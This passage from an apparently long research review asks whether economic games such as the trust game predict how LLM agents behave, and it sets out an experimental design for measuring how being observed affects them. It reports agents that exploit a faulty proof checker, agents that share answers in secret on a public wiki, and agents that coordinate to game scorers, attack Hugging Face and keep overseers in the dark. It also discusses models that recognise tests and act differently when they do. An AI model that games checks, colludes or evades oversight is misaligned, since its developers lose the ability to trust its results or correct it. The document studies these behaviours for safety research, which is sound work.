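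A trust game could separate these effects. If a trustee returns more in a single round when told that a powerless overseer is watching, something other than its payoff in the game is affecting its choice. Letting the same overseer impose fines would then show how much more the trustee returns when it can be penalised.

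## Whether play in games predicts conduct in other tasks

Developers want to know how agents will behave when they write software or check each other's work. A trust game helps only if play in the game predicts this behavior. Two studies test part of this connection by comparing models' play with their statements and with how easily another agent can persuade them. Evidence from longer tasks comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind and two incidents in which agents, apparently OpenAI's, cooperated without permission.

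### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

Social scientists disagree about whether people who say they trust others also send more money in a trust game. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, looked for the same link in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They measured how much one copy of a model trusted another copy in three ways:

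- The model answered 18 questions about its partner, adapted from a scale that psychologists use with people in close relationships.
- It played 36 versions of the investment game and similar games, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- Its partner argued against the answer it would normally give to 434 disputed questions, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and to 1,225 comparisons between two politicians. A changed answer counted as trust.

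Before each test, the researchers tried to build trust. They had the two copies make small talk, gave the model a friendly conversation written in advance, told it in its standing instructions that it had a long working relationship with its partner, or combined those instructions with small talk. The partner's argument on each question stayed the same, so it can't explain why some approaches made the model easier to persuade.

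All the approaches made the models easier to persuade, but their effect on investment was much less consistent. They mostly increased investment by Gemini, had little effect on GPT-4o, and made DeepSeek invest less when the stakes were high. Small talk combined with the instructions increased persuasion the most but did worst in the investment games. Across about two dozen variants, the correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. Buyl and colleagues conclude that checking trust with questionnaires or classical trust games "can hide deeper vulnerabilities".

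Those correlations compare ways of building trust. A developer choosing between models would want to know whether the model that invests more is also easier to persuade, which can be judged roughly from the scores before any trust-building. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that a model always gave the most trusting response.

| Model | Games, $10 | Games, $100,000 | Persuaded, disputed questions | Persuaded, politicians |
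|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 71 | 36 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 78 | 61 |

Gemini invested the most cautiously and was the easiest to talk out of an answer. A developer who chose it for its caution with money would have picked the model that a partner could most easily persuade. With only three models, there is a one-in-six chance that the ranking by amount invested at $10 would be the exact reverse of the ranking by how easily they were persuaded, so the result is a reason for caution but not evidence of a general rule.

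Whether persuasion measures trust is also debatable. Buyl and colleagues did not test a neutral conversation of the same length, so any conversation might have made the models easier to persuade. They suspect that the high questionnaire scores come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, which could also explain the changed answers. A model that changes its answer after small talk is still vulnerable, whatever the reason.

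### Stated beliefs and play

Asking a model how it would play takes less work than running the game. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* tests whether the answers match how the model plays, using Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. Each model then played the investor, with $10, as 50 different characters. If it had said that older people trust more, its older characters should have sent more money.

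The table gives the median correlation across nine traits between the order a model predicted and the order in its play. A value of 1 means the orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What the researchers asked about | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
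| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not improve the predictions overall, but the wording of the question affected them considerably. When asked about trust in general, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the age groups in exactly the opposite order to its play, but when it also saw the rules, the correlation between its age ranking and its play was 0.80. Even the high medians are weaker evidence than they appear, because some traits have very few values. Citizenship has only two, so guessing would give a perfect score half the time.

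The models' estimates of how much a trait mattered were also inaccurate. All three correctly predicted the order for openness, but in their estimates of the dollars sent, the share of the variation attributed to openness was wrong by 54 to 56 percentage points.

Reminding models of their own stated beliefs before they played improved the match between beliefs and play in some of them. Giving them different beliefs tended to make the match worse. In repeated games, the models' forecasts of their own moves became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Kumar and colleagues' copies of Qwen had a similar problem, sending more money while expecting less back. If a model can't reliably predict its own play in a game whose rules it has just read, its account of how it would treat colleagues in a long project deserves even less weight.

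These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may predict their own behavior more accurately. The researchers also asked the models about groups of people, so a wrong prediction may reflect a poor theory of human trust rather than a poor ability to predict their own behavior.

### A hundred agents proving theorems

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used a task much closer to real work. In it, 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to write proofs for 71 mathematical problems. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read a shared library of accepted proofs and report problems to the organisers. Their instructions required genuine proofs. The first accepted proof of a problem closed it to all the other agents.

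After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one of them discovered that the automatic checker would accept false proofs. The exploit spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9 |
| Followed the rules at first, then used the exploit | 5 |
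| Blew the whistle on it | 24 |
| Remained unaware of it | 62 |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 objected to it, although no agent had instructions to police the others. One found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped working until the organisers fixed the system. Another confirmed the fault, raised it on the public board, filed a report and left. Some argued that the agents that cheated should lose their credit and that the problems should be reopened.

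The agents who cheated were also cooperating, at least in part. Accepted proofs went into the library automatically, so an agent could reveal the exploit without meaning to. But some agents explained it to others in private messages. A purely selfish agent would have kept quiet, because in a race each new user of the exploit is another rival for the remaining problems.

Because the rules rewarded whoever submitted first, 14 agents in 100 were enough to take every remaining problem. A trust game might have shown that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treats partners honestly, which would have been true of most of the agents but a poor predictor of this outcome. In a trust game, a trustee that cheats 14 per cent of the time harms investors in only 14 per cent of rounds.

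The theory of penalties would have predicted the agents' conduct better. The whistleblowers could not remove a proof, reopen a problem or punish anyone, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time, so selfish cheats had no reason to stop.

The theory explains less well why 24 agents reported the exploit. Some had a selfish reason, since reopening the problems would have given them another chance to win credit. The agents who stopped work or left gave up some chance of credit, though perhaps not much once the false proofs were winning. The split is also less precise than a count of 100 suggests, because the agents were reading one another's messages. One early warning may have led to several others, and a second run could divide quite differently.

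### Answers on a public wiki

In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers gave the agents a way to communicate. The agents in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, and three other researchers published the report in September 2026. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki.

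The agents had timed tasks that involved looking up answers to a series of questions, usually five. They asked one another for answers and pooled their results. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), agents sometimes posted the answer to a question, and agents that got the same question later used it. The posts began in May 2026, and open coordination increased sharply on 16 June.

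The researchers call this collusion, meaning cooperation that gave the agents an advantage their developers did not intend. It is also collusion in the broader sense of cooperation at a third party's expense, because whoever set the task wanted to train or measure an agent's ability to find answers and instead got the results of copying.

The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many used names that referred to the company, about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, and the wiki received visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI had not seen the report before publication and could not meaningfully respond to its findings.

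Motives are much harder to establish. The researchers could read only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, and did not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The posts show that agents helped one another, but not whether they did so out of generosity, in the hope of getting answers back, or because they treated all the agents as one team.

### Agents that gave up their own success

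Investigators had far better access to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what happened when some of the agents found each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

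About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set, so they worked together on ways to get a passing score. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

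Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments for the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs while supplying useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and also approached agents that believed they could no longer pass because they had seen a forbidden answer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

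That reasoning makes the sacrifice look less dramatic. Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability p of passing its own task, and that its experiment would raise the chance of passing by x for each of n other agents. Let w be the weight it gives to another agent's success relative to its own. If the experiment is certain to end its own chances, it should go ahead when

w × n × x > p.

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and x = 0.01, w needs to be only about 0.007. A trustee in a single trust game gives up $1 for every $1 it returns, so it will return money only if its w is above 1. In a dictator game where the experimenter triples the gift, a model will give only if its w is above one third. A model could therefore keep every dollar in both games and still give up its own task for the group.

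The agents may have misjudged p. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never ran that check. Some agents may therefore have given up a passing score because they wrongly thought they could not get one.

Not every agent gave in easily. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and finally seems to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for such cases: the agents may have yielded to pressure because training made them agreeable, they may have picked up ideals of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching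 a shared goal.

Games could help separate these explanations. An agreeable agent should give more when others press it and much less when no one can send messages. An agent trained to pursue group goals should help teammates more than rivals, even without messages. Wijk and colleagues report that an OpenAI researcher told them the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but they did not investigate whether that training caused the behaviour.

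The record of who wrote what is good, but the account of the agents' motives is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they estimate that these agents wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages on the main board. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to find and summarise the important passages. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

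### What the games leave out

Players in a trust game are told the payoffs. The ExploitGym agents had to guess how the scorer worked, and much of what they did for each other depended on a wrong guess. In the DeepMind experiment, the agents that changed sides had come to treat the checker, rather than their written instructions, as the real rules. Game results show what a model does when it knows what each choice is worth, but not what it will believe about its rewards when it has to work them out.

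The games also allow few moves. An investor can stop sending money, and in some versions it can warn other players, but it usually can't report a partner to the person in charge. Play in these games would therefore not have predicted that 24 of the 38 agents that knew about DeepMind's exploit would object, or that none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the ExploitGym board would alert OpenAI. Axios reports that only a handful considered doing so.

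Several things could explain the difference between those two results. The DeepMind agents had a channel for reports and were losing problems to the cheats, whereas the ExploitGym agents mostly had the same goal. The models also differed. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so their data would not include an agent that noticed it and stayed away, and 700 attackers out of 1,200 is not the rate at which these models would join an attack. An agent that doesn't volunteer a report may still answer honestly if asked, as Cahyono's colluding agents did when an auditor questioned them.

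Agents on the ExploitGym board did have some named partners. They gave themselves names, answered requests and took orders from coordinators they recognised. But much of their help was available to anyone who read the board, as on the wiki. A helper could not easily withhold it from one agent that had not helped in return, so the public goods game is a closer match than the trust game.

In *CoopEval*, recent models contributed almost nothing to the common pot in a single round, but contributing lowered their own scores, which they had been instructed to maximise. An agent gives up almost nothing by posting an answer it has already found, so even this game could have misled a forecaster into expecting that agents would not share answers with strangers. Games in which helping requires a large sacrifice can't show how freely agents will help when they have little to lose.

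The experiments in which agents checked each other's work would probably have been a better guide, because they showed pairs breaking a rule together to get work accepted. Like the incidents, they involved a task, a scoring rule and a reason to get round that rule. But this judgement is made in hindsight, and no one appears to have tested whether the same models' scores in a trust game and a long shared task correlate. Such a test would need more than one model, since copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up on both sides at DeepMind. Outside researchers can't include the internal model behind most of the ExploitGym agents, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access for research.

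## How to design and read an experiment on observation

If agents play differently when someone watches, researchers still have to show that the watching caused the difference, which is a question of internal validity. This is hard with language models because a prompt that mentions an observer usually changes other things too, and details that should be irrelevant can change play more than any observer has.

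### The same game in different units

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how agents play. Copies of one model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner got 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a constant, and tried ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from dollars to cents, so an agent that tries only to minimize its penalties should play the same way at every scale.

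All five models failed this test, over 10,000 games. The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, but rarely gaps as wide as these. Grok's cooperation rate followed no trend. It was 88 per cent when the penalties were multiplied by 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. The five models' rates moved in different directions, so their average varied by only 15 points and described none of them well.

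Using the same payoffs in the watched and unwatched conditions may not avoid this problem. In the persona comparison, each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the larger scales, Claude cooperated 21 points more often as a cooperative player than as a selfish one, but at the two smallest scales it cooperated 22 points less often. If the units can reverse the effect of that description, they might also reverse the effect of a sentence about an observer.

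Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told that it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told that it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is the cover story, in which the players were suspects under interrogation. A "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. The same ambiguity would be worse in an experiment on collusion, where an agent can cooperate with its partner or with its overseer but not with both.

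Translation can introduce errors. Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Proverbio and others in which English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. The same error may explain part of that result, because Proverbio helped to write the software from which Han and colleagues took their prompts.

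### How much does wording matter?

Two studies appear to disagree about how much rewriting a scenario changes cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game moral cover stories, such as rival companies deciding whether to train on private user data. It then rewrote two of its set-ups in three ways each and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

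That result is reassuring only for rewordings that keep the story. Adding a moral story raised GPT-4o's cooperation from 20 to 68 per cent. The test may also have missed an effect of rewording if cooperation in the chosen set-ups was already close to zero or 100 per cent.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, got much less stable results. In their public goods game, two models each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and falsely told others that they were playing themselves. They also instructed each model to favour the collective or its own payoff, or gave it no such instruction. In the first study, telling models that they were playing themselves instead of another AI changed average contributions by up to 4 points out of 10.

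The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. They also stopped reminding the models of the rules and the opponent's name each round, and stopped asking for reasons. The table shows how the opponent's name changed contributions when both models had the selfish instruction.

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
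| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Long and Teplica describe the effect as conserved and slightly less pronounced, but their figures suggest a bigger change. Across all 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of them. Some of those reversals are between values close to zero, and the wording may not be the cause, because three things changed at once. But a reader of only the first study would have expected selfish models to be much more generous towards themselves, and the second study hardly supports that.

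Running more games with the same observer notice does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from its wording. Suppose the notice's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. An experiment with three wordings then has a standard error of at least 5.8 points, however many games it runs. With 25 wordings, that minimum falls to 2 points.

### Familiar games, copies and stated goals

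A model that recognises a game from its training data may give the textbook answer whether or not it is observed, which would hide any effect of observation. The model may also imitate accounts in its training data of people behaving better when watched, and so produce an effect. Recitation alone can't explain the results of Han and colleagues' experiment, because the textbook answer is the same at every scale. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, reduce the problem by describing the prisoner's dilemma without its usual wording.

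Playing a model against a copy of itself can exaggerate the effect of an observer. Suppose a notice directly raises an agent's cooperation by d points, and each extra point of cooperation by its partner raises it by a further r points. If both copies see the notice, cooperation eventually rises by

d/(1 − r).

With d = 5 and r = 0.5, the experimenter would measure 10 points, half of which comes from the copies responding to each other. This correctly measures the notice's effect on the pair, but it is twice the agent's own response to being watched. Using a partner controlled by a simple program avoids this feedback.

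Copies can also behave differently because they know they are copies. In Long and Teplica's first two studies, when both players had the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave less if it was told that its opponent was also Sonnet 4. In a third study, four real copies played together, and telling them so raised contributions by up to 2.5 points. That study also used larger groups, so the use of real copies is only one possible reason for the reversal.

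An instruction to maximise payoff, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, can also hide an effect of observation, because an obedient agent will ignore an overseer who can't change its payoff. But omitting the instruction doesn't guarantee a useful baseline. Backmann and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, yet without a moral story DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 0.7 per cent of the time and Qwen3-235B never did. With baselines this low, an experiment could detect an increase in cooperation under observation but not a decrease.

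Researchers can judge an agent's motive more safely by changing what it stands to gain and seeing whether its choice changes than by reading its reasoning. Long and Teplica had another model rate how cooperative each agent's reasoning sounded and compared the ratings with the agent's contributions. Only 5 of 72 correlations were negative, but a model that chose first and made up a reason afterwards would produce the same correlations.

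### What "you are being watched" adds

Comparing agents whose prompt says "you are being watched" with agents whose prompt doesn't mention an observer is a poor test of observation, because the added sentence can change behaviour in several ways.

It may imply a consequence, since an agent can expect a penalty even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

The sentence may also hint at the desired answer, which is called a demand effect. The notice in Riemer and colleagues' pricing game stated that the government was checking for collusion, and the one in Jung and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma awarded a point for cooperating. Even neutral text can seem like pressure when it is repeated. In one game of Long and Teplica's first study, Sonnet 4's output included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules" and described the reminders as increasingly emphasising competition. Such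 remarks were rare, but a notice about an observer could be read the same way if it appears every round.

Or the agent may conclude that it is being tested and act as it thinks a well-behaved model would in a test. That would be a real effect of observation, but the observer would be the experimenter, not the one named in the prompt.

The comparison group causes trouble as well, since an agent told nothing may already assume that someone is watching. Let e be the true effect of believing that one is watched, t the share of agents in the watched group who believe it, and a the share who believe it in the other group. The experiment measures

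(t − a) × e.

If the true effect is 20 points, 90 per cent of the agents told they are observed believe the notice, and half of the agents in the other group assume an observer anyway, the measured effect is 8 points. If every agent in both groups assumes an observer, the measured effect is zero.

### How often models suspect a test

Nobody knows the value of *a* for a trust game, but research on evaluation awareness suggests that it is not zero. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a language model to check Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In 9.5 per cent of a sample of real conversations with users, the checking model found reasoning that expressed a suspicion that the conversation was meant as an evaluation. Some of those users may have been testing Qwen, but a game with numbered rounds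 and a payoff table presumably looks even more like a test.

Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two versions of Claude Opus, and Donnelly and colleagues cite its figures:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

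Awareness fell by about four fifths when measured by spontaneous remarks, but more than tripled when measured by asking the models. Asking may itself make a model suspicious, so the second measure could be too high, but a researcher who relied on spontaneous remarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better at spotting tests. Both models have since had successors, whose figures may differ.

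Looking inside a model is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it believes it is being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each answer. They then tried to predict the label from the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, using ten simple classifiers and two more elaborate methods, but none did so reliably.

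The label is imperfect too. In one set of agentic tasks, the original Qwen had voiced suspicion 13.5 per cent of the time, but the trained copy produced the sign in only 0.4 per cent of cases, even when its prompt stated that this was an evaluation. This makes the methods' failure less conclusive, but experimenters still can't currently rely on them to identify which agents in a "private" condition thought they were in a test.

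*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) emphasises that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate. The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

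These studies concern safety tests, so they don't show how a model that suspects it is being tested would treat a partner in a game. They do give a reason to measure behaviour directly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) ranks differences in behaviour first among the kinds of evidence that a model recognises tests, partly because outsiders can check them without access to the model's internals.

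### A design that separates the motives

A better experiment would vary who sees the agent's choice, what the observer can do, and whether cooperation hurts anyone.

The agent is always the trustee, and the investor is a program that sends $10 in each of ten rounds whatever the trustee does. The trustee learns this from the prompt, so it has no reason to reward the investor in the hope of getting more money. The trustee receives $30. It can keep everything, or it can give up $10, which is doubled so that the investor gets $20.

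The experimenter provides the extra $10 in the harmless game, while in the harmful game it comes out of the account of a customer who gets nothing in return. Unlike the usual trust game, this design multiplies the amount returned, because otherwise any harm to a customer would depend on the investor's choice instead of the trustee's.

Every prompt includes a rule from whoever set the task. In the harmless game, trustees should give up the $10. In the harmful game, nobody should take money from customers. Because all five observer conditions include the rule, the sentence about the observer doesn't need to hint at what the observer wants. The conditions are:

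- **None mentioned.** A sentence of similar length about something irrelevant replaces the notice.
- **Stated privacy.** Nobody will see the agent's individual choices. To make this true, a program could keep only the number of times each agent returned money and delete everything else, much as the envelopes and mailboxes did for human subjects.
- **Public record.** A new investor sees each choice and entrusts another $10 to the agent only if it returned money. The agent can keep the resulting $30, and nobody records what it does with it.
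- **Powerless overseer.** An inspector working for whoever set the task sees every choice but can't change anyone's payoff or tell anyone else.
- **Overseer with penalty.** The same inspector fines the agent $15 each time it breaks the rule.

The table shows what three simple kinds of agent would do. The payoff-maximiser cares only about its own money. The approval-seeker does what it thinks its observer would like, and takes the money when it believes nobody is looking. The rule-follower obeys the rule whoever is watching. "Return" means giving up the $10.

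| Condition | Payoff-maximiser, harmless | Payoff-maximiser, harmful | Approval-seeker, harmless | Approval-seeker, harmful | Rule-follower, harmless | Rule-follower, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | Keep | Keep | Depends on whom it imagines | Depends on whom it imagines | Return | Keep |
| Stated privacy | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Return | Keep |
| Public record | Return | Return | Return | Return | Return | Keep |
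| Powerless overseer | Keep | Keep | Return | Keep | Return | Keep |
| Overseer with penalty | Return | Keep | Return | Keep | Return | Keep |

The payoff-maximiser normally keeps the money, because it gets $30 by keeping it and $20 by returning some. With the public record, it returns some, because doing so brings another $30 from the next investor, for a total of $50. With the fine, it returns some in the harmless game, because the fine reduces the payoff from keeping to $15. In the harmful game, the fine applies to returning and reduces that payoff to $5, so it keeps the money.

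All three agents behave identically when the overseer can fine them. An experiment with only that condition could show that oversight works but not why, and researchers couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the overseer lost its power. In the harmless game, the payoff-maximiser and the approval-seeker behave differently when the overseer is powerless. In the harmful game, the rule-follower behaves differently from the other two when there is a public record, because future investors reward a trustee that takes the customer's money for them.

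Many real models return something even when no observer is mentioned, which makes the harmful game more useful than the table suggests. If a model's choices depend on what the inspector would think of them, the powerless overseer should make it return more often in the harmless game and less often in the harmful one. If "an inspector sees every choice" only prompts it to be nice to its partner, returns should rise in both. Both explanations predict a rise in the harmless game, so an experiment with only that game can't distinguish them.

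The ten rounds can also help show why an agent behaves differently when observed. If it is trying to avoid a hidden penalty, the difference may fade after several rounds without one, whereas an agent seeking approval has no reason to change.

To avoid the faults described earlier, the researchers should write many versions of each notice, use several payoff scales, and have someone check that the translations set the same goal. They should also keep the relationship between the players the same in both games. Backmann and colleagues found the most cooperation in a story where cheating harmed the other player, and less in stories where it harmed the public. But the players were business partners in the first story and competitors in the others, so the comparison can't show how much the models' cooperation depended on who was harmed.

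After the last round, when questions can no longer affect play, the researchers can ask each agent who could see its choices and whether it thought it was in a test. The answers would give rough estimates of t and a. To check that the model understands the game, the researchers can explicitly instruct an additional group of agents to finish with as much money as possible. If those agents don't behave like the payoff-maximiser in the table, the model has probably misunderstood the game, and its other results mean little.

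### How many games it takes

Suppose agents return money 60 per cent of the time in private, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

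where p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.7 and p is their average, 0.65. The result is about 356.

An agent that returned money in one round will probably do so in the next, so ten rounds by the same agent are not ten independent decisions. If each agent plays m rounds and the correlation between its rounds is ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as they would if rounds were independent. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many, or about 1,320 rounds from 132 pairs. For the same reason, Han and colleagues resampled whole pairs when they calculated their margins of error.

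The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and it may be too low for some models. In Han and colleagues' games, Qwen and Grok each made the same choice in all ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Claude. Some of that consistency came from mixing personas and payoff scales, but the table shows how much the correlation matters, so a cautious researcher would estimate it in a pilot first.

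| Rates to tell apart | Independent decisions | Pairs, correlation 0.3 | Pairs, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 31 | 53 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 132 | 228 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 545 | 942 |

The last row matters because suspicion in the comparison group shrinks the measured effect. If a true effect of 10 points shows up as 5, the experiment needs about four times as many pairs. Runs at a temperature of zero don't count as independent unless the prompts differ, because that setting makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

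How to interpret a result of zero also depends on sample size. With 20 pairs per condition and a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about ±18 points, so a study of that size could easily miss an effect as large as any in the table's last two rows.

The full design has ten combinations of game and observer. At 132 pairs each, it needs 13,200 decisions per model. Han and colleagues paid between about $4 and $67 per model for 40,000 decisions, so a third as many would cost roughly $1 to $22. Their models answered in a word or two, and models that reason at length would cost far more. Even so, money is not the main reason for small samples in this field.

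Testing ten combinations also gives researchers many chances to find an effect by accident. Comparing each of the other four conditions with stated privacy, in both games, makes eight comparisons. If these were independent and no observer had any effect, there would be a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The researchers should therefore choose their main comparison in advance.

The best candidate is the difference between the powerless overseer's effects in the two games. If the overseer raises returns by 10 points in the harmless game and lowers them by 10 in the harmful one, the difference is 20 points, and about 66 pairs in each of the four groups would be enough. If it affects only the harmless game, the difference is 10 points, and each group needs about 264 pairs.
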